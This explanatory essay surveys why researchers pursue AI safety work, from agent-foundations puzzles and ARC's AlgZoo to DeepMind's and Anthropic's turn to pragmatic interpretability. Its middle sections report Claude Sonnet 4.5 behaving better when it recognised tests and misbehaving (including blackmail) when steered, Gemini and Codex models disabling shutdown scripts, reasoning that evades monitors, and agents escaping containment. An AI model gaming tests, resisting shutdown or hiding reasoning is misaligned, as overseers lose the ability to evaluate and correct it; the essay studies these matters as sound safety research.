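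Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give the agent unrealistic expectations about the actions it avoids. For example, a robot might almost always turn left and turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly, because a damaged robot would do many other things badly, so it keeps turning left for no good reason. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random works better, because it can learn realistic expectations if it meets similar choices often enough. This helps little with a choice that comes only once.

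A mathematician could enjoy this problem without ever having heard of AI risk. People easily take the $10, so they must have some workable way of thinking about actions they won't take, but nobody knows how to write it down. To reason as people do, the agent would need to work out what follows from a statement it can prove false. In ordinary logic everything follows from such a statement, and most philosophical accounts of "what if" don't cover logical impossibilities.

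Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is also a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, then "□P → P" expresses the system's consistency, and Löb's theorem implies that any system able to prove this can also prove the contradiction. Logicians usually encounter Gödel's result as a limit on what arithmetic can prove about itself, but here the closely related Löb's theorem determines which banknote a machine picks up.

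### Two lenses

According to Garrabrant and Demski, most people who worked on such problems did so because of AI risk, and wanted future developers to understand their systems and rely less on trial and error. Because the arguments over which insights AI safety needs are long, *Embedded Curiosities* sets this case aside and asks what difference it makes to look at the same problems with curiosity.

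A researcher with a practical lens wants a plan, and a plan needs premises about what future AI will be like. Early in a field those premises are weak, and a researcher impatient for firmer ground is tempted to lean on "whatever shaky premises we have on hand". With a curious lens, the researcher looks for the source of the confusion, which the essay calls "the blank spots in our map". That encourages people to recheck their assumptions, including the ones their plans depend on.

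The essay says, however, that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason we privilege these research directions". It recommends a curious attitude at times, as a psychological counterweight to the practical one. This defence is more modest than Bau's, because it values curiosity as a way to keep researchers with a practical goal from fooling themselves. It is also based on the researchers' impressions from their own experience, with no data comparing people who work in the two ways. Curious researchers, in turn, are presumably tempted to stay with a problem because it is beautiful.

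Garrabrant, who led the MIRI team working on these questions, described the change of emphasis more bluntly in a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the first post in the series. When a reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency represented, Garrabrant replied that it was a repackaging of the team's earlier work around "one central curiosity based goalpost". The team used to present a list of "things we wish we understood about aligning AI", and now it presented mostly the same problems as "a central mystery of the universe".

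Garrabrant did not think it was a coincidence that the problems suited both descriptions, because people had originally found them by noticing which mysteries related to AI were unsolved. If Garrabrant remembers this correctly, curiosity helped choose the problems before anyone presented them as a safety agenda, so it is not just a new justification for old work, although it may sound like one.

The same comment compares this research to science and most other alignment work to engineering. The engineers start with a plan for safe AI, look for what would go wrong, and try to fix it. Garrabrant's team tried to build up understanding until the problem looked easier. Garrabrant illustrated the difference, imperfectly by his own admission, with a story told by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had given Hubinger a puzzle about getting simple robots through an arbitrary maze.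 Hubinger proposed solutions and tried to break them, whereas Garrabrant's habit was to prove everything he could about the robots until he found a solution among the results. Garrabrant conceded that the scientific approach is more likely to succeed if powerful AI is still a long way off.

### Whether the puzzles matter for real systems

An elegant puzzle may be irrelevant to any system people build. In a discussion of *scott aaronson is joining openai to work on ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that alignment had historically been "pretty divorced" from how machine learning works. The five-and-ten problem looks like a good example, because language models learn from text and feedback and don't choose their words by searching for proofs about their own source code.

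Garrabrant and Demski argue that the basic concepts people use to think about agents must be wrong, since the concepts break down as soon as the agent is part of its world. They think developers who build very powerful systems while still using those concepts will be in a bad position. Ordinary work on making AI more capable probably won't correct the concepts, because it is possible to build a mind without understanding it, as evolution did when it produced the human brain. In most cases, Garrabrant and Demski don't directly connect a research problem to a particular failure. They don't imagine a future system failing because it is "too Bayesian", or engineers writing one in second-order logic.

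This answers the complaint that the examples are unrealistic, but it makes the research hard to judge. If a problem isn't tied to a prediction of a particular failure, it is difficult to say what event would show that solving it had been necessary or a waste of time. The example of evolution supports the view that capability can arrive without understanding, but it doesn't show that safety requires the missing theory.

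### A complexity theorist and a geometer

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is best known for his work on quantum computing. He had known about people worried about AI risk since about 2005 but had kept his distance from them. He thought that even if they were right, so little was known about future AI that any attempt to reduce the risk would probably be useless or harmful.

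When readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, Aaronson said he needed a technical question that interested him and that he might be able to answer. He said he had an "absolutely terrible track record" with topics he merely felt he should work on, and that his whole career had consisted of "letting myself get nerd-sniped by one puzzle after the next". To nerd-snipe someone is to show them a problem so interesting that they can't leave it alone. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and asked whether he was serious. In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work at the company on the theory of AI safety.

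The puzzles Aaronson listed came from his own field. One was how to learn in an environment where a single wrong query might kill the learner. Another was what it means to explain a network's output, and how much computation it takes to find an explanation. A third was how a weaker agent could verify the behaviour of a stronger one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has surprising results about this kind of verification. One, IP = PSPACE, implies that a checker with modest computing power can test the answers of an immensely powerful and untrustworthy machine by asking it a series of random questions. AI safety researchers asked Aaronson whether such theorems could help with a powerful AI. His short answer was that they might, on some level, with more work.

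His motives were mixed. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had made worry about advanced AI seem prudent to him, and researchers could now test their ideas on real systems. He also thought that Paul Christiano, once his undergraduate student, and others had laid the foundations of a proper mathematical theory. He admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable, and that his principled reasons for waiting might be self-serving. He said he would save the galaxy if he found a way, but his goals were to learn new things, write some papers and have a break from teaching. He seems to have needed an interesting puzzle before he would join, but it was not his only reason.

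Aaronson's year at OpenAI became two, according to the World Science Festival's profile of him. Near the end of his time there, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would keep looking for "juicy open problems in complexity theory" connected to AI safety, beyond the few he had already found, and that he expected to recruit students to work on them.

Daniel Murfet's curiosity came well before his concern about risk. He was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne when he read about scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors shrink predictably as it gets more data and computing power. In an interview, he recalled first thinking that this was going to be "super cool". He compared himself to someone watching the first steam engines and wondering about heat. He was "curious to understand why it worked" and had no great wish to make the engines run faster.

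The mathematics that attracted him is singular learning theory, which comes from a book by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. Training can be pictured as a descent through a landscape in which height stands for error and each point is one setting of the weights. Many settings usually share the same low error, and together they form shapes with corners and crossings, which geometers call singularities, rather than a neat bowl. Murfet points out that two different algorithms can give identical answers and still sit at low points with different shapes around them. Geometry then offers a precise way to describe how the algorithms differ.

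Murfet had read about AI risk years earlier without taking it very seriously. An essay on scaling in 2020, the abilities of GPT-3, and the influence of one of his students made him start to worry. He also had a motive separate from curiosity and fear. After a computer program defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, he began to doubt that his contributions to pure mathematics would matter for long, and his interests drifted towards AI. In the same interview, he said it wasn't yet obvious to him whether deep mathematics could help with alignment. By early 2025, he had left academia to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, according to his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

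Murfet thinks mathematicians will join the field if someone presents its open problems in a way that grabs their attention. He considers a problem deep if it concerns something universal, like the scaling laws, rather than a quirk of one network design. A University of Sydney programme he helped organise in November 2025 started from the premise that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point", though this is the organisers' impression and not a survey result. *Announcing Timaeus* lists two founders with master's degrees in theoretical physics, but a degree isn't evidence of a motive. Aaronson and Murfet do describe their reasons in detail, and in both accounts a good problem motivated them in a way that a warning had not.

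### AlgZoo

In January 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other researchers to solve a more concrete puzzle, which was to explain how the networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* each perform a simple task. The collection contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Such a network reads one number x at a time and keeps a short list of activations, h, as its memory. At each step it updates the memory by the rule

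new h = ReLU(Wh + vx)

where W and v hold weights and ReLU replaces every negative entry with 0. After the last number, a further set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and reads only two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC understands it well enough to have written a perfect version by hand. If the numbers are a and b, the handmade version's memory ends up holding ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The first position's score is the first memory entry minus the second, which always equals b − a, and the second position's score is a − b. For the list 3, 1, the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

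The trained network does much the same thing, but a little less precisely. By analysing its weights, ARC calculated that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Finding this out by testing would have taken tens of thousands of lists.

ARC wanted a definition of full understanding as well as an accurate estimate. It adds up, in bits, the surprise in the facts an explanation relies on and any surprise that remains once the explanation is known. The understanding is full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network. For this network, ARC checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, made four comparisons, and confirmed two near-equalities worth 11 bits each. The total is about 40 bits, and ARC considers it plausible that training applied about the same amount of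 selection.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC understands | Accuracy of a handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | All of it | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Part of it | 99%, with a larger memory |

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons in its memory, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others compute the maximum with a recent number left out, which helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC therefore set the challenge of calculating the accuracy from the weights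 at least as precisely as random testing can with the same amount of computing.

The puzzle drew in some readers, as Aaronson's commenters had hoped alignment would draw him in. Martin Keane said he got "nerd-sniped" by it and that it had "been good fun to work on." He found that the network became 100% accurate when every number except the two largest was set to zero, and that its memory follows a spiral through time, with the angle encoding position. Another reader fitted a simple formula to four of the neurons and matched their activity closely (R² = 0.992), but had not yet looked at ten of the others. Neither produced the estimate ARC wanted, though Keane thought the work was getting close.

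The objection about real systems applies less to AlgZoo than to the five-and-ten problem. AlgZoo's networks are trained, as language models are, and a language model can easily do the same tasks. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely will practically have to understand these networks first. That makes AlgZoo a useful test of ambitious reverse-engineering, though a method that passed it could still fail on a network billions of times larger.

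ARC has since turned to an easier version of the problem, in which the networks are untrained and have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that predicts a wide network's average output from its weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The method breaks down as the number of layers grows. ARC then announced a contest to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and acknowledged that good methods for trained networks remained difficult "even for tiny models".

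ARC does this research because of risk. It would eventually like to ask whether there are unusual situations in which an AI system would undermine human control, which tests of the system's behaviour alone may not reveal. But the conviction behind the research comes from mathematics and physics. *Returning to ARC*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2026 when he came back to lead the organisation, appeals to what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, there is a reason, and people have nearly always found such reasons. Christiano writes that physicists have no name for the principle, but they assign graduate students to such puzzles until they make sense.

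Christiano thinks it very likely that neural networks obey this principle too. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanations will be practical, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

A solution might not satisfy a curious person. ARC wants an automatic procedure that yields correct estimates, and it says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. Entrants in its contest can submit code written by language models without understanding it, although a separate prize rewards ideas explained in a report.

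## The case for choosing research by its effect on AI risk

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to choose research questions carefully. Few people know how to study the inside of a language model. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a year spent on a question that turns out not to matter would use up much of the time those people have left to help. They should start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to a problem they can make progress on now.

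Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest version of this argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. They concede that "in a strictly technical sense" they have given up on ambitious reverse-engineering, but they have kept its purpose, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

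The team had two main reasons for the change. First, progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed them, both their own and other people's. One obstacle is self-repair: when an experimenter switches off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part was doing. Second, the models had become more worrying and therefore more useful to study. Before 2025, the idea that a model might recognise a test and behave better during it was almost entirely theoretical. By the end of that year, researchers could observe it. Problems have since appeared outside tests too. *Media Monitor*, again relaying MIT Technology Review, mentions revelations in summer 2026 about swarms of AI agents that had broken containment and disrupted the public internet, often without their makers' knowledge.

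### From a theory of change to a task

The team starts with a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a better outcome in the world. From this they choose a North Star, a goal that would bring people closer to being ready for AGI. The goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly. The researchers instead pick a proxy task that they can measure on a model that exists today.

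| Theory of change | Goal for future models | Proxy task today |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently during tests | Suppress this behaviour in a current model that recognises tests |
| Catch an AI that is scheming against people | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a known goal into a model and have researchers who don't know it look for it |
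| Improve the way developers fine-tune models | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data in which every example contains the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. The team warns that people can easily get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set and miss every strategic lie. The hidden-goal exercise has a similar weakness. The researchers searching for the goal had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the exercise was a clever text search, which might not be possible with a real schemer.

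In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why the procedure needs both a goal and a task. Researchers fool themselves easily, and an objective task helps them check whether an insight is true. But a true insight can still be useless, so the task also has to track a goal that matters.

Researchers should also choose problems that suit their skills. For interpretability researchers, the team lists experience with activations and weights, and practice in testing rival explanations of strange behaviour. Nanda imagines a company that catches its model inserting a serious security hole into important monitoring code. Nanda expects the response to be inadequate unless someone can show whether the model was confused or malicious. Interpretability researchers are well placed to find out which, even if they never look at a neuron.

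### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test

In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. This happened because the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, not because it had become perfectly aligned. The tests were therefore measuring how the model behaved when it believed it was being tested.

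More realistic tests would be the obvious remedy, but they are hard to make. A model like this can recognise text that another language model wrote, which rules out most cheap ways of producing test scenarios. Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried steering instead, using what Nanda affectionately calls "incredibly stupid methods". They took two prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They recorded the activations for each and subtracted one from the other:

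v = h(test) − h(real user)

The direction v is a rough proxy for the model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers then reran the alignment tests while steering the model away from v. With this recognition partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

A single pair of prompts was enough to make the direction, and nobody had to explain how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though the field had spent years on them. The DeepMind team concludes that a very incomplete understanding of a model can already be useful for safety.

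The team also names a confounder. Sonnet 4.5 might never have misbehaved on its own, and the direction v might have contained something related to misalignment as well as the recognition of tests. Steering would then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, and the 8% would apply to a model that the researchers had altered. The team doesn't think this happened but says that anyone using the method has to check for it. The check is more important because several other steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail. They may have stopped the remarks without changing the model's belief, or the direction that did lead to blackmail may have added something extra. Comparing its effect with that of unrelated directions of the same strength would help to separate these possibilities.

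This is only one case study of one model, so it is limited evidence for the pragmatic approach. The team describes its own account of the tests and steering as an illustration of lessons from many projects. The case also fits the procedure imperfectly, because Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

### Reading before dissecting

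The DeepMind team calls its preference for simple tools "method minimalism". Researchers should first try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes, and build something more complicated only when these fail. The team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are drawn to fancy techniques because they are intellectually satisfying.

It applied this advice to an apparent case of a model resisting shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal when a message warned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over two instructions it couldn't both follow, to finish the problems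 and to let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model always complied.

A researcher who started with the network's circuits might have spent months reaching the same conclusion. The result is specific to Gemini, however. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, and the DeepMind team couldn't look inside those models to find out why.

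### Two premises

The team says a key premise of its argument is that a researcher's main priority is to make AGI go well. Someone who simply wants to understand networks has less use for a theory of change, though the team would still want that person to test ideas on objective tasks.

The second premise is that the work should produce results within about ten years. The team thinks this applies even if AGI is twenty years away, because progress will come through shorter steps, and researchers who get regular feedback will take those steps faster. It describes basic science without clear milestones as "fumbling in the dark". The team also thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, and it especially values work that would be ready by then, because today's researchers can most influence futures in which AGI arrives that soon.

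Each premise gives the approach some support on its own, but a person can accept both and still prefer a more ambitious programme. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet that attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on", and he planned to spend the next six months pushing it forward. He shares the DeepMind team's concern about risk and its sense of urgency, but they differ over how likely complete explanations are to work and how much safety people can get without them. People who agree to put risk first can therefore still disagree about which research to do, though their argument should be about which research would reduce risk most.

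### Rules for curiosity

The team wants to keep a role for curiosity, which it considers "genuinely powerful for generating research insights". It distinguishes focused projects, which start from a proxy task, from exploratory projects, in which curiosity guides decisions, and recommends three safeguards for the exploratory ones.

The researcher should start in a setting that is likely to be useful for several reasons, such as the reasoning of current models or a real case of deception. The team leaves toy models and very small language models off its list because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems. It accepts that such projects can be excellent but thinks they need a more convincing goal and proxy task. Work on the modular addition network and AlgZoo would both have to meet that standard.

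The researcher should also set a time limit for exploration. Until it runs out, they can follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks, although they should stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks and allows more when experiments are slow. A researcher who has found no proxy task by the end may set one more limited period but should then move on.

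Finally, the researcher should validate the insight on a task, which can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. The prediction shouldn't depend entirely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a sparse autoencoder feature that looks as if it represents awareness of tests is weaker evidence than a change in how often a model commits blackmail when it is steered with a direction made from prompts about tests.

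A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin shows how this can work, though the team that supervised it gives a tidied account. The two researchers wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length, so they compared a reasoning model with its base model. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model continued fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so.

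They devised a task only after this. Nobody had needed the task before, but it could show whether the idea was wrong. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

### What a two-week limit might cost

The obvious danger of a deadline is that it kills slow ideas. Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a researcher can fit 26 two-week explorations into a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning up something valuable. The chance of at least one success is

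1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%

A colleague who spends the year on two six-month projects needs about a 49% chance of success on each to do equally well. If spending longer on a project adds little to its chance of success, the short explorations are clearly better. If good ideas take months to show any promise, a two-week check will lead researchers to abandon them, and the 5% figure is too high. The long projects could also be the better choice at much lower odds if their successes are far more important. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for interpretability.

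The team responds to the objection that the most important insights come from undirected exploration by saying, "We think this might be true!" It agrees that work driven purely by curiosity has sometimes been highly fruitful, and that some fraction of the field should ideally pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that fraction should be. They add that the two-week limit can be treated as a time to check in, when a researcher who has new ideas or signs of progress can continue, provided they make a deliberate decision to do so.

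A commenter under the post argued for a larger concession, doubting that anyone could have stated a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, for example, would have had to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The commenter added that constantly thinking about impact and ten-year payoffs might steer people away from such discoveries. Like Galileo's example, these cases show that a great discovery doesn't need a plan for impact, but they don't show how a researcher worried about AI risk should spend the next two years.

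### Whether curiosity already gets too much of the field

The team's advice is about what the next researcher should do, given what everyone else is doing. The team expects basic science led by curiosity to take up more of the field than its value justifies, because this is the work that "many researchers find most appealing". If so, an additional researcher would do more good by moving towards pragmatic work, even though basic science is valuable.

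This is the team's impression, which it does not support with a count of projects or a survey of motives. The mechanism is plausible, since people who enjoy difficult puzzles often become researchers, and the team has noticed the same attraction in itself. It has also supervised students and been disappointed by its own work on sparse autoencoders. But it finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

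The available figures are too limited to test the claim. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability occupied the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. A test would need a comparable figure for work led by curiosity, and a way to classify projects that are both. Showing that one kind of research is over-represented relative to its value would also require an estimate of that value, which the two sides dispute.

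Incentives could also push in the other direction, since a company may prefer research that helps it release a product. The DeepMind team rejected the suspicion that it had changed course to prove itself useful to Google, saying that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the companies had made similar arguments earlier.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, in December 2026. Its main project had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year toward research that it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter horizon than the DeepMind team's ten years.

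*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) gives an idea of what the older project involved. It describes the "ambitious hope" of reading a network as people read a computer program. The weights are a natural place to start because they apply to every input. However, some connections between components are useless or even harmful to the model's performance, and may exist only because many features share limited space. A large weight can join two components that are never active together, so a reader might infer a function that doesn't exist. The Anthropic researchers studied these misleading connections in a trained transformer with a single layer. Commercial models have many layers, so the hope of reading one like a program was still far from fulfilled.

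Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly about present-day needs. One concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer, which is among the easiest things for a human or another program to monitor. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read activations become more important.

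The incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions have also created demand for something like forensic work. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. The shift had a technical reason too. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have become good enough for Anthropic to use in its production monitors. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

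The team still does basic science, studying how models think, at several levels of abstraction, and how training in some situations affects their behaviour in others. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", in that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. How training generalizes is a deep scientific question, and a developer who could answer it could also better predict the effects of the next round of training.

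Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved in the same direction within about a year. That is good evidence about what experienced people now think is worth doing, but the two decisions weren't independent. Lindsey gave feedback on a draft of the DeepMind post, and Lindsey's team supplied the post's main example. The announcements also can't show that the new priorities will reduce risk more than the old ones would have.

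### The claim that the field never had much promise

Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years before either team changed course. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) respond to the optimism in Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability. They too want research money to go where it reduces risk, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is a poor use of it.

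Hendrycks and Hiscott argue on theoretical grounds that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole is hard to derive from any one of them. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If someone could, the model probably needn't have been so large. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, a serious loss for safety because those cases are often the dangerous ones.

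Hendrycks and Hiscott review the field's record and conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences. They also cite a months-long DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, which found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so they were at most part of the explanation.

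They recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which involves finding meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and altering those patterns to change behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports him. The steering direction there was a pattern across many neurons, and it worked without anyone tracing a circuit, so the case counts as a success for research on model internals but not for reverse-engineering.

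Hendrycks and Hiscott also attribute the field's persistence to researchers' tastes. They argue that AI researchers tend to be mathematically inclined, and that many are "neats", an old term in AI for people who want tidy principles, as opposed to "scruffies", who accept whatever works. Their essay in AI Frontiers describes mechanistic interpretability as "an attractor for researchers with neat aesthetic tastes". The DeepMind team makes a similar claim about what researchers find appealing, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher because they doubt that the field has any plausible upside. They present no data on researchers' tastes either. Even if they are right about those tastes, the order people hope to find may still exist.

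Cammarata has since given the most direct reply. He argues that most neurons make sense as they stand. If so, the field's poor record came partly from weak tools and a mistaken belief that networks were tangled. He proposes that researchers study neurons and circuits directly and use AI agents to run experiments at a scale that people can't manage. This would answer the complaint that one circuit takes months of human effort. It would also weaken the argument about compression, because an explanation stored in a searchable catalogue doesn't have to fit into one person's head, just as engineers can maintain a large program that none of them has memorized.

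In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap provided more systematic evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama 3.1, for instance, one neuron adds the same name, "John", for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Facts were still spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons were generally related to the fact, so the knowledge was readable.

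This answers the objection that the parts are meaningless better than the objection that there are too many of them to add up. The second part of the study matters more to someone who puts risk first. In it, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott list unlearning among the successes of representation engineering. On a benchmark for hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A developer who looked only at the lower test score could have released a model that still contained the knowledge.

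## The case that understanding and usefulness belong together

Shone and Dunlap's study of unlearning was useful for safety as well as for understanding neurons. Some researchers think this combination should be ordinary, and that nobody has to choose between understanding AI and making it safe. Some of them argue that open-ended science is the best route to safety, so even someone very worried about risk should spend less time predicting impact and more time on deep questions. Others argue that a single project can aim at both understanding and usefulness. These views are easy to confuse, but a person could accept one and reject the other, for instance by believing that pure science makes the world safer in the long run but that projects with mixed aims do both jobs badly.

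### Breakthroughs nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote the comment about Newton and Darwin under the DeepMind team's post. His complaint that reasoning about impact steers people away from such discoveries applied to much of AI safety, including pragmatic interpretability. Ngo thinks a generation of safety researchers has learned to look for small interventions with predictable benefits. He thinks that considering only plans that should work within ten years creates a sense of scarcity and tension, which makes discovery less likely.

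In the discussion that followed, Ngo sorted safety research into three kinds. Some of it, in his view, doesn't try to solve misalignment and mostly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Some is engineering, which looks for ways to fix misbehaving models. The rest is science, which he wants more of because it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, people will know a system is safe before they rely on it. Engineering might also prevent a catastrophe, but people would be depending on luck. Ngo worried that work on one of the DeepMind team's goals, stopping models from acting differently during tests, could begin as engineering and drift into producing evidence for persuasion.

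Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work could succeed here should usually prefer it. Shah listed several methods that might prevent a catastrophe, such as monitoring the reasoning that models write down, but granted that they might work without anyone being able to know it in advance. Shah also pointed out that "engineering", as the two were using the word, included a lot of academic work that most people would call science.

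Ngo and Shah both rely on their impressions of history rather than on systematic counts. They could both be right, since most progress might be incremental even if the largest single advances come from open-ended work. Their underlying disagreement is about what sort of problem alignment is. Seat belts, better brakes and safer junctions reduced road deaths without any new theory of motion, but nobody could have arrived at a nuclear reactor by improving coal furnaces. If alignment is like road safety, Ngo's advice would waste scarce researchers, but if it needs a theory that nobody has, Shah's would produce many improvements that fail when it matters most.

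### Choosing a science without predicting its effects

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo had already explained which science he wants. People tend to call research "alignment" if it makes AI systems more aligned and "capabilities" if it makes them more capable. Ngo thinks this distinction fails because the effects of good research are hard to foresee. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, arrived at laws that also apply to everything on Earth. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because that depends on how difficult they expect alignment to be.

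Ngo therefore recommends judging research by two features that people can see from the start. One is a focus on the worst case, meaning rare misbehaviour that may appear only when a model expects to get away with it. The other is a scientific approach, particularly one that studies cognition as well as behaviour. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner described responses to stimuli and thought science couldn't study internal mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that a set of learned responses couldn't explain how people handle a huge range of sentences they have never met. Ngo thinks that when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, predicting its behaviour will likewise require knowing what goes on inside it.

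His examples form a grid:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Making models larger | RLHF | Resistance to adversarial attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Science of training methods | Helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do |
| Science of cognition | Interpretability based on human concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

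Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left, though he admits the exact placement is subjective. He puts agent foundations, which studies puzzles such as the five-and-ten problem, in the most favourable position.

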